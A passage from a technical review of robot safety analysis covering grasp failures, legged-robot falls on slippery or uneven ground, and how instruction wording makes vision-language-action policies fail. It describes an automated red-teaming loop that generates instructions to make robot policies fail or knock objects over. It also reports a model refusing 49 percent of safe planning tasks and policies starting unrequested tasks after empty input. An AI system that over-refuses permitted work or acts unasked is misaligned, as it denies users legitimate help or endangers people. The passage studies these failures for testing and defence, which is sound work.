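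Contact with neighbouring objects sometimes causes few grasp failures. In *A Real-World Grasping-in-Clutter Performance Evaluation Benchmark for Robotic Food Waste Sorting* (2026), collisions with surrounding objects made up less than 10 percent of failures for each of three grippers. Food scraps may move aside when touched, whereas bottles can topple. *No Need to Look!* (2025) tested an arm with touch-sensitive skin that finds objects by bumping into them. On the real robot, the objects usually fell over, and the gripper could not pick them up once they had fallen. In simulation they more often slid along the table, so a simulated test could miss most of this problem.

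The number of objects in a scene is therefore a poor predictor of failure. *Object Pose and Shape Estimation for Grasping* (2026) compared three methods in simulated scenes of one, five and ten objects. All three got worse as the number rose, but the one that started with the highest success rate declined the most, because it relied on an image model that often filled in hidden parts incorrectly. Fei and colleagues' tests of VLAs also fit this, since extra objects barely affected half of the models, while moving the target hurt them badly.

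A single object property predicts failure well only at the extremes. If an object's weight exceeds what the grip can support by friction, and nothing else holds it up, it will fall whatever the policy does. Below that limit, experiments comparing policies and controllers on the same objects show that the outcome depends on how the property combines with the policy's training, the grip controller and the arrangement of the scene. None of these experiments varied mass and friction together, or either one together with clutter, so how often such combinations cause real failures is still unmeasured.

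### A failed grasp may be harmless

These success rates measure whether the robot completed its task. SOTIF is concerned with hazardous behaviour, and a failed task is not always hazardous. For example, nobody is hurt if the hand misses a bottle and leaves it on the shelf.

In the blind-grasping study, the robot succeeded in none of five attempts with the ball and one of five with the egg, but it dropped the ball five times and never dropped the egg. If both had been glass objects lifted over a kitchen floor, only the ball would have broken. Across all 100 attempts, the failure rate was 73 percent and the drop rate was 35 percent. Using the failure rate as P(B | T), the probability of hazardous behaviour given the trigger, in the earlier risk formula would therefore overstate the risk of drops by a factor of two.

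The 23 emergency stops are harder to classify. Luo and colleagues write that they typically followed unsafe arm and hand positions or movements beyond the permitted workspace. The stops may well have prevented any harm, so the robot as a whole behaved safely, but the policy had to be stopped in almost a quarter of its attempts. Developers who count only what happened after the stop can't judge how much they are relying on the safety limits.

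A grasp that counts as a success can also be hazardous. Ke and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the robot lifted the object and carried it for five seconds without a visible slip or drop, so a glass that cracked but stayed in the hand would pass. This matters because BODex, which held every rigid object, pressed on soft ones with up to 3.6 times their weight on average, compared with 1.2 times for *TacDexGrasp*. A test that checks only the target object would also pass a robot that delivered the right bottle after pushing another one off the shelf. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), which had experts watch the runs to classify failures, found that when robots collided, they almost always hit something other than the object they were dealing with.

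Testers should therefore record at least whether the robot dropped, damaged or knocked over anything during each attempt, and whether it picked up the wrong object. Whether any of these is hazardous depends on the object and on who is nearby; dropping a knife usually is, unlike dropping a sponge.

### What to list, test and limit

Developers who list triggers in advance can use the grip formula to replace two vague entries, "heavy" and "slippery", with "any object whose weight comes close to 2μF", which they can calculate. They can weigh the objects the robot is supposed to handle and measure their friction as Ke and colleagues did, by slowly opening a grip until the object slips. The list should also include objects much lighter than those in training, which would count as safe under the formula. Entries for clutter should name the mechanism, such as "a bottle that hides half of the target",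 because "a cluttered shelf" is too vague for a tester to set up.

Developers who search for triggers by testing can use the same calculation to choose their hardware trials. A 0.5-kilogram bottle at μ = 0.5 has a wide margin with 10 newtons per finger, so they would learn little about slipping from testing it. Near the slip limit, a small change in water, weight or grip position can decide the outcome, and simulation is least reliable. Developers should focus their hardware trials there and vary mass and friction together.

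*TacDexGrasp* is good evidence that a controller can limit harm without knowing what triggers a failure. Its success rate with long objects was 80 percent, compared with 45 percent for BODex, without being given their mass, friction or balance. However, its fingers press with at most 2.5 newtons. A 200-gram object at μ = 0.4 needs 2.45 newtons from the thumb if the other fingers press against it, which leaves almost no spare force for an off-centre grip. The sensors also update only 30 times a second, which was too slow for some sudden slips. A developer using such a controller still has to find out which objects exceed these limits, and needs other protection against knocking over neighbouring objects and picking the wrong bottle, which no grip controller can prevent.

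## Do surface changes predict when a legged robot falls?

Friction limits every walking policy, however well it was trained. A foot holds as long as

F_h / F_v < μ,

where F_h is the horizontal force between the foot and the floor, F_v is the downward force and μ is the friction coefficient. Suppose a 35-kilogram robot puts its whole weight, about 343 newtons, on one foot, and its gait needs a ratio of 0.3, or 103 newtons of horizontal force. A dry floor with μ = 0.6 can supply up to 206 newtons. A wet one with μ = 0.2 can supply only 69, so the foot slides.

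The ratio depends largely on step length. In slow walking, the force on the foot points roughly towards the robot's centre of mass. If the foot lands 21 centimetres ahead of a centre of mass that is 70 centimetres above the floor, the ratio is 0.21 / 0.7 = 0.3. To avoid slipping on the wet floor, the foot would have to land less than 14 centimetres ahead, so a robot may cross a floor with short steps when it would fall with longer ones. On a slope, even a robot that is standing still needs friction, and the ratio is the tangent of the slope's angle, which is 0.36 at 20 degrees. With μ = 0.2, the robot starts to slide at about 11 degrees.

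The edge of a step upsets balance differently, because the ground can push only on the part of the foot that touches it. A robot can normally correct a forward lean by pressing harder with its toes, but not if they hang over the edge.

Soft ground tilts under the foot when the robot leans, which makes the lean worse. As a rough model, treat the robot as a rigid body with locked ankles, standing on an even bed of springs. It topples if its weight pushes its feet down by more than

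δ = L² / 12l,

where L is the length of the foot and l is the height of the centre of mass. For a 21-centimetre foot and a height of 70 centimetres, the limit is about 5 millimetres. A robot can stay up on a softer mat by moving its ankles or taking a step, but it has to keep correcting. Sand gives way without springing back, so the foot comes to rest later and lower than it would on a hard floor.

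Loose stones can roll after the robot has shifted its weight onto them. A floor that accelerates, as in a braking tram, affects balance like a slope, with 1 m/s² equivalent to a slope of about 6 degrees. A loose rug can slip under the foot or against the floor, and it slips first wherever there is less grip. For example, a rubber foot may grip the rug while the rug slides across polished wood.

### What the robot can find out before it steps

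Depth cameras and lidar measure the shape of the ground but rarely its friction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model*, measured how much a policy benefits from knowing the shape in advance. Their policy makes a Unitree G1 humanoid imitate recorded human movements while adapting its footsteps to a map of nearby ground heights. With the correct map, the simulated robot completed 94.0 percent of its trials on uneven terrain. The rate fell to 69.2 percent when the map showed flat ground everywhere, and to 58.1 percent when the testers shuffled the heights in the map. The policy began to adjust about a third of a second before the foot would have reached an obstacle. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, found a similar benefit for a four-legged robot, whose policy reached terrain level 3.1 in training with a height map and 1.4 without one.

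A height map doesn't show that a floor is wet, and water may even hide the floor's shape. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *SOLO*, which describes a walking policy for humanoids, that transparent or reflective surfaces can corrupt depth readings, and a puddle can be both.

Once a foot is on the floor, proprioception can help estimate friction. *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain* (2025) describes a way to do this and reports tests on a real four-legged robot. However, a foot that doesn't slip gives only a lower bound on the friction coefficient. If the gait requires a coefficient of at least 0.3 and the foot never slips, the joint readings would be much the same whether the coefficient is 0.35 or 0.9.

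### Stepping from one surface to another

A robot may walk safely on each of two surfaces and still fall when it steps from one to the other. Suppose the kitchen robot from the earlier examples strides on dry tiles at a ratio of 0.3. On wet tiles it starts cautiously, slips a little and settles into short steps at a ratio of 0.15. Each floor has enough friction for the gait used on it. But when the robot walks from the dry tiles onto the wet ones at full stride, its first step there still needs 0.3, and the wet floor can supply only 0.2. The triggering condition is the boundary combined with the speed at which the robot crosses it, so a tester who starts the robot from a standstill on each floor would miss it.

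A memory of recent movements doesn't help with that first step. The humanoid policy trained in *Hiking in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhuang et al., 2026) receives the last eight joint readings, taken 50 times per second, which cover 0.16 seconds. At the boundary, all eight readings come from the dry floor.

There is good experimental evidence for this kind of trigger where the shape of the ground changes. In *RPL*, Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 with front and rear depth cameras to walk forwards and backwards over slopes, stairs and stepping stones. In simulation, the full policy completed a course of all three in all ten trials in each direction. A version without the component that reduces the influence of the camera facing away from the direction of travel completed none of its ten forward trials and two of its ten backward ones. In the forward case they illustrate, it fell while going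 down the stairs, when the front camera showed stairs and the rear camera still showed stepping stones. This version had learned to imitate its teacher policies about as accurately as the full policy, so the training results did not reveal the problem.

Changes in friction may well cause similar failures, but the trials in *RPL*, *SOLO* and *Hiking in the Wild* tested changes in surface shape, so their counts don't measure how often a robot falls at the edge of a wet patch.

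### Training ranges as an unstated ODD

The nearest thing to a stated ODD for a walking policy is often a table of domain randomization ranges in an appendix. These ranges can include static friction, which applies until a foot slips, and dynamic friction, which applies while it slides. Sun and colleagues varied static friction from 0.6 to 1.0 and dynamic friction from 0.4 to 0.8. Wang and colleagues used wider ranges, 0.3 to 1.6 for static friction and 0.3 to 1.2 for dynamic. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 0.3 to 0.6 for gravel in *UniReLo*, a policy that gets a fallen humanoid up and walking again. The wet floor in the example has a friction of 0.2, which is below all of these ranges.

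Turning such a table into a real ODD takes some care, because physics simulators usually combine one friction value for the foot with another for the ground. The range for the robot's feet alone isn't enough to determine which floors the training covered.

A policy can still work at or beyond the limits of its training range. Zhang and colleagues trained on stairs with treads at least 25 centimetres deep, and the real robot also managed 22-centimetre treads. In the *SOLO* trials, the robot crossed a 50-centimetre gap and climbed a 40-centimetre platform ten times out of ten, although both were at the limit of its training range.

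The ranges can also leave out a kind of disturbance entirely. Zhang and colleagues trained their robot to carry things by applying forces to its hands, but only vertical ones. In one real trial, a 2-kilogram load swung on its hook and the robot failed. A 2-kilogram load swinging out to 30 degrees pulls sideways with about 8 newtons, so listing "carries 2 kilograms" in an ODD would be misleading unless it also excluded swinging loads.

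Wang and colleagues state that the policy must stay within the terrain ranges it trained on, and that they did not model slippery, granular or moving ground. Their lowest friction value therefore does not show that the robot can handle slippery floors.

### Edges that hold in simulation and not in reality

The real *RPL* robot completed six of ten trials on its whole course, three of five without a load and three of five with one. Of the four failures, two came from landing too close to the edge of a stepping stone, one from landing near the side edge of the stairs, and one from the swinging load. The robot's feet are 21 centimetres long and the stones measured 25 centimetres, so a centred foot had 2 centimetres to spare at each end. In simulation, the same policy succeeded in every trial on a similar course.

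*SOLO* did much better, succeeding in 69 of 70 real-world trials, ten on each of seven terrains. The one failure was again on stepping stones. The robot also walked 1.5 kilometres outdoors without a fall or a reset, and separately climbed more than 100 stairs in one run. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one misstep ended an *RPL* trial over the whole course, while each *SOLO* trial covered only one terrain. A person steered the robot in both sets of trials.

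Zhu and colleagues studied edges more closely. A policy that saves energy tends to take short steps and put its feet on the nearest edge, which works in simulation. They therefore added a penalty for stepping on edges during training and compared the resulting policy with one trained without it. The foot area in the table is the share of the foot that the ground supported in simulation.

| Terrain | Edge penalty | Foot area supported | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
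|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | Yes | 77% | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs up | No | 68% | 100% | 8 of 10 |
| Stairs down | Yes | 67% | 99.95% | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs down | No | 50% | 99.82% | 6 of 10 |
| Deep gap | Yes | 84% | 100% | 8 of 10 |
| Deep gap | No | 21% | 99.94% | 3 of 10 |

Ten trials per row are too few to rank the terrains, but 28 successes in 30 trials against 17 in 30 is a clear difference. In simulation, the two policies are practically indistinguishable, so anyone searching for triggers by counting simulated falls would have concluded that the gap was harmless for both. The share of the foot on solid ground, which the simulator also recorded, was a better warning than the number of falls.

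Terrain alone is a poor predictor of falls, even within one simulator. Sun and colleagues compared three ways of building a height map from camera images, using the same training method for each. On the hardest stepping stones, the robot succeeded in 96 percent of runs with their own method, and in 3 percent and 0 percent with the two older ones, which blurred the edges of the stones. The same stones would be a minor triggering condition with the first method and a near-certain one with the other two.

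### Which movement on which surface

The movement a robot attempts matters as much as the ground. Wang and colleagues tested five movements on eleven terrains, with 30 simulated trials per pair (1,650 in all). The table gives success rates in percent for some of these terrains and for flat ground, which they tested separately.

| Movement | Flat | 10° slope | 13.5° slope | 20 cm box | Stairs, 10 cm risers | Stairs, 15 cm risers |
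|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Run | 100 | 100 | 83 | 60 | 73 | 30 |
| Dance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Backflip | 100 | 77 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cartwheel | 100 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 43 |

Whether the robot failed depended on both the terrain and the movement. Running accounts for 59 of the 99 failures across all eleven terrains, but none of those happened on flat ground. The tallest stairs account for 38 failures, none of them while the robot was walking. Recording only the terrain would give 15-centimetre risers a failure rate of 25 percent, which is far too high for walking and far too low for running. The difficult movements also failed on different terrains, with backflips failing only on slopes and running mostly on boxes and stairs.

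These results come from the simulator that the policy trained in, and the success rate was 4.9 points lower in a second simulator. Each cell has an uncertainty of around 10 points, so the difference between 77 and 83 percent means little. The robot fell in 2.4 percent of trials. Another 3.6 percent counted as failures because the robot strayed too far from the movement it was meant to imitate, which may be harmless.

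The effect of friction also seems to depend on how the robot moves. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) compared two walking policies on a real low-friction surface, one trained with varied friction and one without. The policy trained with varied friction was steadier. On carpet there was little difference between them, so a test there would not have shown the benefit of the friction training. On the low-friction surface, the robot slipped with both policies when it walked backwards, which a forward-only test would have missed.

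The software below the policy also affects the result. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) describes a test on oil-coated plastic film, with the robot's feet also wrapped in plastic. A controller that coordinated the whole body performed better than one that drove each joint towards its target. The robot also walked on an ice rink, soft sand and deep snow. The force ratio sets a friction limit for a given gait, but results like these make it hard to name a friction value below which legged robots in general fall.

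### Does getting up again protect anyone?

Getting up can't undo harm from the fall itself, such as an injury to a child the robot landed on. But a good recovery policy keeps the robot from blocking a staircase, and nobody has to come close to lift it.

Xu, Chen and colleagues count a robot's recovery from a fall as successful only if it gets up, walks as commanded and doesn't fall again. In simulation, *UniReLo* achieved this in 98.0 percent of trials on flat ground, 97.1 percent on gravel, 93.3 percent on a 10-degree slope and 89.2 percent on a 15-degree slope. It had an advantage because it had trained on these same terrains. The researchers also tested earlier methods on the simpler task of standing up and staying up. HoST succeeded in 83 percent of trials on the 10-degree slope but only 23 percent on gravel, while HUMANUP succeeded in 54 percent on the slope and 61 percent on gravel.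 Whether gravel or the 10-degree slope is harder therefore depends on the policy.

On the 15-degree slope, robots using the earlier methods often got almost upright and then slid or drifted downhill. When HoST's robot stood up and fell again, the second fall came 0.9 seconds later on average. Someone who sees the robot standing and walks over to help could be next to it when it falls. A robot that stays down after falling on a slope may therefore be safer for people nearby than one that keeps trying to stand.

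In *Humanoid Mobility via Attention-based Contacts* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a real G1 robot got up after a failed landing from a jump, and after a perception error had tipped it over. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) presents a learned controller that reduces the impact of a fall and brings the robot down in a chosen pose. A softer landing should also hurt a person underneath less. But a controller that chooses its landing only to protect the robot could turn it towards someone as easily as away, so it would need people's positions as an input.

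Keeping people at a distance is more dependable. Zhu and colleagues recommend constant supervision and, in public places, a marked zone that keeps bystanders out of the area where the robot could fall. A robot 1.3 metres tall can reach at least that far when it topples. If it is running at 2.5 m/s and the fall takes a second, it can travel another 2.5 metres, for a total of 3.8 metres. At a walking speed of 0.5 m/s, the total is 1.8 metres. Stairs and slopes extend this distance.

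### Floors and movements on one list

A list that pairs surfaces with movements could have included many of the failures above, while a list of surfaces alone would have missed most of them. The friction formula gives some of the entries. For example, a robot that stops from 1 m/s in 0.4 seconds decelerates at 2.5 m/s² and needs a ratio of about 0.25, so it can stop this way on a dry floor but will slide on a wet one with μ = 0.2. This makes it even harder to find a safe stop for a robot that has to balance. The kitchen robot's list would have rows for dry tiles, wet tiles, the rug and the boundaries between them, and columns for walking, turning, backing up, carrying and stopping. Developers can cross out the pairs that physics rules out and compare the rest with the training ranges.

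The formula can't show how a policy behaves below the friction limit, so the remaining pairs need tests. Simulation can find bad combinations of terrain and movement, as the running and cartwheel results show. For edges and wet floors, the evidence favours real trials with the robot on a tether, which should include crossing from one surface to another at full speed. Even a complete table of floors would miss some causes of falls, because adversarial tests of the ANYmal controller caused falls on flat ground.

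Limits on movement can reduce the risk from surfaces that nobody listed. Zhu and colleagues used separate policies for running and for stairs, and made the robot stop and stand before switching between them. A developer could also forbid running on stairs, or shorten the stride whenever a foot slips. Such limits still depend on an assumption about friction. With the centre of mass at 70 centimetres, a foot that lands 14 centimetres ahead will just hold at μ = 0.2. On ice with μ = 0.05, it would have to land within 3.5 centimetres, which is too short a step for normal walking. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to know how slippery the worst floor in the building is, or keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

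## Does the wording of an instruction decide whether the robot fails?

Changing one or two words in a request can make a robot fail at a task it otherwise does reliably. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, asked the VLA π0.5 to turn on a stove in 50 simulated layouts. It succeeded in all 50 with "switch on the stove" and in one with "switch on the hot plate". The layouts were the same both times, so calculating friction or weight would not have predicted the failures.

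Other policies have the opposite weakness and carry out a familiar task even when the instruction is gibberish. Both can be dangerous, but they need different tests and remedies.

### Four kinds of request

The table shows the closest ISO 21448 category for four kinds of request. Applying these categories to robots is an extension of the standard.

| Request | Example | Closest category | Why the category is disputable |
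|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Switch on the hot plate" | Performance insufficiency | If the ODD permits only certain wordings, this one is outside it |
| Underspecified | "Take the cup", with two cups in view | Insufficiency of specification | The user left out the information, not the developers |
| False assumption | "Bring the cup from the table", when the table is empty | Insufficiency of specification | If the developers did require a check, the robot's failure to notice is a performance insufficiency |
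| Unsafe | "Put the plastic box in the oven" | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | The user may have no idea that the oven is on |

In the two-cup example, the user's vague request is the triggering condition. The insufficiency of specification is in the developers' requirements, which lack a rule for when the robot should ask for clarification.

Researchers also use "false premise" in different ways. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of when robots should decline a request, uses the term only for requests whose goal has already been met, such as closing a closed drawer, and treats requests that involve missing objects separately. *VLN-NF* (2026), on robots that follow navigation instructions, uses it for instructions that refer to missing objects.

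Misuse is the hardest category to define. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse, so it does not cover a shop customer who tricks a robot into hitting someone. At the other extreme, a request to carry a drink past electrical equipment is ordinary use, and the robot only has to take precautions.

### Policies that ignore their instructions

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) instructed a policy to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movements as before. When they took the bottle away, the arm grasped at the empty spot. They call the models' apparent stability under changed instructions illusory and attribute it to memorised motions, but their introduction describes the same models as severely sensitive to paraphrase.

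Such a policy may do something nobody asked for. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six policies in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. With an empty instruction, every policy started to move in all 200 runs, and five of the six completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5 to 94 percent of runs. They cite earlier work in which OpenVLA-OFT responded to gibberish by turning on the stove or putting a bowl on it. If a speech recogniser drops a sentence, the robot could therefore turn on a stove and start a fire.

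### Policies that depend on the exact words

In other tests, paraphrasing the instructions greatly reduced success. According to results collected in *CoBoVLA* (2026), models succeeded in 97 to 99 percent of runs with the standard instructions but in only 46 to 76 percent with LIBERO-Para, a set of paraphrased instructions for the same tasks.

Watts and Cui looked for the smallest edits to an instruction that change how often the robot succeeds. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points for π0 and by 56 for π0.5. π0 put an eggplant on a sponge in 69 percent of runs when the instruction called the eggplant purple and in 8 percent when it did not, but on another task the word "purple" lowered the success rate by 30 points. The plainest wording is not always the best. In one comparison, π0.5 succeeded in every run with "fire up the stove" and in 6 percent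 of runs with "turn on the stove". Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of wordings for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but differences of 90 points over 50 runs are not.

The problem also occurs on real robots. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 controlled a Franka arm that had to put an apple in a pan. The apple always started in the same place. The robot succeeded with the standard instruction but with only five of 14 other wordings. "Grab the apple and set it on the pan" and "apple on pan" worked, while "Move the apple onto the pan" failed. So did a version with typing errors, the vague "Put the apple away", and a long request that specified the angle of approach. With each wording, the robot either met every goal or failed almost completely, which suggests that each wording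 was tried only once. The results show that π0.5 is sensitive to wording, but they can't be used to rank the types of rewording.

### What reconciles the results

The best explanation comes from Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. They gave each policy the instruction for a different task in the same scene and measured how often it still completed the original one. If s₀ is the success rate with the right instruction and s_w the rate with the wrong one, the share of success that depends on the instruction is roughly

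(s₀ − s_w) / s₀.

If a robot has only ever fetched one bottle from a certain table, the policy can infer the task from the scene alone, so s_w is close to s₀ and the share is close to zero. Neither a paraphrase nor a nonsense instruction then does any harm. If ten tasks are possible in the same scene, the policy needs the instruction to choose between them. The share is then close to one, and unfamiliar wording can make the run fail.

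Across three policies and four sets of tasks, paraphrases reduced success only where this share was high. The original OpenVLA depended on the instruction almost everywhere, and a single paraphrase cut its success on one set from 85.6 to 47.6 percent. For the stronger OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, paraphrases reduced success only on LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share a kitchen, and OpenVLA-OFT lost just 10.4 points there. The salad-dressing result fits this explanation if the layout revealed the task, as it does in most of the LIBERO sets.

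π0.5 also seems to respond to language mainly on tasks from its fine-tuning. In Watts and Cui's tests, convoluted requests cut its success on those tasks from 97 to 47 percent. On other tasks, its success stayed at about 50 percent whatever the wording.

"Paraphrase" also means different things in different studies. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) notes that *LIBERO-PRO* swaps words, such as "grab" for "pick up", whereas LIBERO-Plus may call a plate "the flat surface used for holding food". The paraphrases by Li and colleagues kept every reference to an object. They lowered OpenVLA-OFT's performance on LIBERO-Goal about a third as much as those in LIBERO-Para, where changes to object names cause most of the drop.

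A tester who overlooks the wording may identify the wrong triggering condition. With the standard instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks with unfamiliar objects. When Watts and Cui searched for the best wording of each task, the gap shrank to 3 points, so most of it came from how the objects were named. A model that handles visual changes well may still be sensitive to wording. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model with the highest average on LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes the scene, ranked only fourth on paraphrased instructions.

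Noise in the robot's own actions may be a greater weakness than wording. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 kinds of disturbance, three of them in the instruction, and found this noise the most damaging. π0 failed completely when the noise reached 5 percent of its maximum. The comparison is loose, because there is no obvious way to match the size of a wording change to a level of action noise.

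### Searching for instructions that fail

Embodied red teaming automates the search for bad wordings. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, look for a set of feasible instructions c₁ to c_N that minimises

Σ R(π, cᵢ) − Div(c₁, …, c_N),

where R is the policy's success rate on an instruction and Div measures how varied the set is. Without the second term, the search could return one bad phrase in N slight variations. The method works as follows:

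1. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, receives a picture of the scene and a short task name such as "open drawer". It writes several lists of instructions that should be feasible but hard to follow.
2. The software keeps the most varied list.
3. The policy attempts each instruction in simulation, and a program checks whether it succeeded.
4. The failed instructions go into the next prompt as examples, and the cycle repeats.

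The policy 3D-Diffuser succeeded in 90 percent of runs with the CALVIN benchmark's original instructions and 53 percent with the generated ones. On RLBench, whose training instructions follow fixed templates, its success fell from 79 to 3 percent. Wordings that the search found with 3D-Diffuser also caused many failures in another policy, GR-1. OpenVLA's success at picking up a drink can fell from 76 to 31 percent, and Karnik and colleagues found no pattern in the wordings that failed.

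Karnik and colleagues also looked at safety, which they defined as not knocking objects off the table. The policy carried out requests that were meant to make objects fall. It also knocked objects down after harmless requests, such as one to turn a blue block by 10 degrees and keep it in place. A filter for dangerous requests would not have prevented the accidents that followed harmless ones. The paper gives only examples, so the frequency of such accidents is unknown.

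Some of the failures may occur because the instruction changed the task, rather than because of a fault in the policy. For a task named "push into drawer", one of the worst instructions is only to find the drawer and open it. A robot that did exactly that would be counted as failing. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when one of them judged that 78 of their 240 paraphrases had changed the task, although a language model had approved them all. Their main results held for the remaining paraphrases, but a tester should still have a person read each failed instruction before recording it as a triggering condition.

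Later work, such as *RedVLA* (2026), has extended red teaming from words to the physical scene. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) keeps the instruction fixed and varies factors such as object and camera positions. It collects a diverse set of scenes in which the policy often fails, then retrains the policy on its successful runs in those scenes.

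### Rewording the request or checking the action

One remedy is to translate each request into words that the policy handles well. Watts and Cui scored 5,453 pairs of tasks and phrases, and a language model condensed the scores into 10 to 20 rules, such as always saying "plate" and never "dish". Another model rewrites each request according to these rules before the robot moves. On 12 tasks not used to derive the rules, π0's success rate rose by 16 to 27 percent in relative terms, but the absolute gain was small. For 363 requests worded by ordinary people aged 11 to 85, the rate rose from 23 to about 28 percent. π0.5's success rate rose from 93.6 to 97.8 percent on tasks from its fine-tuning and did not change on others.

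Rewording an instruction can also change its meaning. If a dish is next to a plate, a rule that replaces "dish" with "plate" will send the robot to the wrong object.

Developers who can retrain the policy can train it on paraphrased instructions, a better-supported option. Li and colleagues did this with OpenVLA for about an hour, and its 38-point loss disappeared. The same amount of extra training with the original instructions left a loss of 32 points. But Watts and Cui tested a π0 that had already trained on paraphrases, and single edits still changed its success by up to 61 points.

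Another remedy is to check the robot's proposed actions against the request. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by generating eight rewordings of the request and sampling five action chunks for each. A separate network, CoVer, scores how well each of the 40 chunks fits the original request. The robot executes the best chunk from the rewording with the highest average score. When a π0 model trained on paraphrases was given instructions from embodied red teaming, this method raised its success rate from 44 to 65.5 percent on familiar tasks and by 13 points, to 62 percent, on unfamiliar ones.

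Watts and Cui could not reproduce CoVer's benefit on their own 12 tasks. On convoluted requests, π0 succeeded in 21.6 percent of runs with CoVer and 24.5 percent without it. On natural requests, it succeeded in 22.8 percent with CoVer and 26 percent without. Watts and Cui reproduced the published baseline with CoVer switched off, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. The gain may depend on the tasks, so a developer should measure it on the tasks the robot will actually do. A poor verifier can replace a correct action with a wrong one. Verification also takes time. With π0.5, producing and checking 16 candidates takes 453 milliseconds, compared with 56 for one unchecked action chunk.

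### Asking, refusing and holding still

When there are two cups, rewording "take the cup" cannot settle which one is meant. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) describes a robot that asks questions until the request is unambiguous and only then starts to move. However, *CLARA* (2026) notes that vision-language models rarely ask for clarification and tend to overestimate how much information they have.

Asking too many questions is also a failure. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao et al., 2026) tested vision-language models as robot planners on 1,092 tasks, each based on a single image. For each task, the model had to proceed, refuse, ask a question or set safety constraints. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score and never agreed to a harmful request, but it failed to proceed with 49 percent of the tasks that were safe as they stood. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, held back on only 2 percent of the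 safe tasks but agreed to 18 percent of the harmful requests. If a robot asks too often, its user may soon say yes without listening. *VLN-NF* found a related problem with missing objects, where a robot that can report "not found" may give up before it has searched properly.

Jang and colleagues tested three ways to keep a policy still when it has no valid task. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six policies. The second method was a gate that compares the first action chunk for the given instruction with the chunk for an empty one, and holds the arm still if they are nearly the same. The gate stopped five of the six policies on inputs that contained no task, but it could also block a valid request if the user wants what the policy does by default. Fine-tuning on examples of holding still prevented unrequested tasks after empty or meaningless inputs,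 but the arm sometimes drifted, and it still started to move when the request was impossible.

To test refusals, *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) pairs each request that rests on a false assumption with a matching control whose assumption is true. Without these controls, a robot that can't do the task at all would seem to be refusing correctly.

### "Stop" and "not that one"

A user who notices a mistake will probably try to correct it while the robot is moving. *DeRail* (2026) tested mid-task instruction changes on a policy that had received extra training on the instruction "remain still". The testers switched to that instruction at five stages of each of ten tasks, discarded the rest of the current action chunk and recorded how much the robot moved over the next 100 steps. In one example, the robot was putting a bowl on a plate and failed to stop.

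A correction such as "not that one" can fail because the robot is already too far into the task. *Causeway* (2026) tested which instructions OpenVLA-OFT could still follow at different points of a task, by checking whether the gripper reached the newly named object. At the starting pose, it could follow all ten instructions. By the last point tested, a robot that had set out to move a bowl could follow only the four instructions about bowls, and in several other tasks only one instruction still worked.

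*Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) proposes a measure that compares how much a new instruction changes the policy's actions with how much they would have to change for the new task. If the actual change is close to zero, the robot is in effect still following the old instruction.

Some of the remedies would make the robot less safe. The rewording pipeline takes at least 3.5 seconds per request, which is acceptable before the robot starts. But if "stop" had to go through it, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel at least another 87 centimetres before the command reached it.

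### Which requests belong on a list

Developers can list many of the ambiguous, false and unsafe requests in advance, because these depend mainly on the scene and the task. They can survey a kitchen and note two similar cups, a shelf that is often empty, or plastic boxes beside the oven. They can then specify when the robot should ask, hold still or refuse. Paraphrases that cause failures are much harder to foresee. Few people would have guessed, for example, that π0 does 44 points better with "pepsi" than with "Pepsi".

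Testing is therefore most justified for paraphrases, which a language model can generate by the thousand. The tests should use scenes in which several tasks are possible, because a policy can ignore its instructions and still score well when only one task is possible. They should also include empty and wrong instructions, and record what the robot does when it fails the task. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) describes failures in which the robot still chooses the right object but doesn't finish the task. Such a failure could mean dropping a glass.

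Limits on speed and force don't help if the robot fetches the wrong bottle, as in the earlier drain-cleaner example. The safest way to handle "stop" is a button or a fixed spoken command that bypasses the policy and triggers a protective stop. "Not that one" takes more work, and the results in *Causeway* suggest halting the robot and returning it to its starting pose before giving it the new instruction. If it is already holding the wrong glass, it must first put the glass down in a place the developers have specified.

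## Is a worn or miscalibrated robot a triggering condition or a fault?

A robot can start to fail at a familiar task even though the floor, the object and the instruction are the same as before, because the robot itself has changed. Motors warm up, batteries run down, gears wear and someone bumps the camera. If a shoulder joint is off by 1 degree and the hand is 0.7 metres away, the hand is off by

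0.7 m × π/180 ≈ 12 mm,

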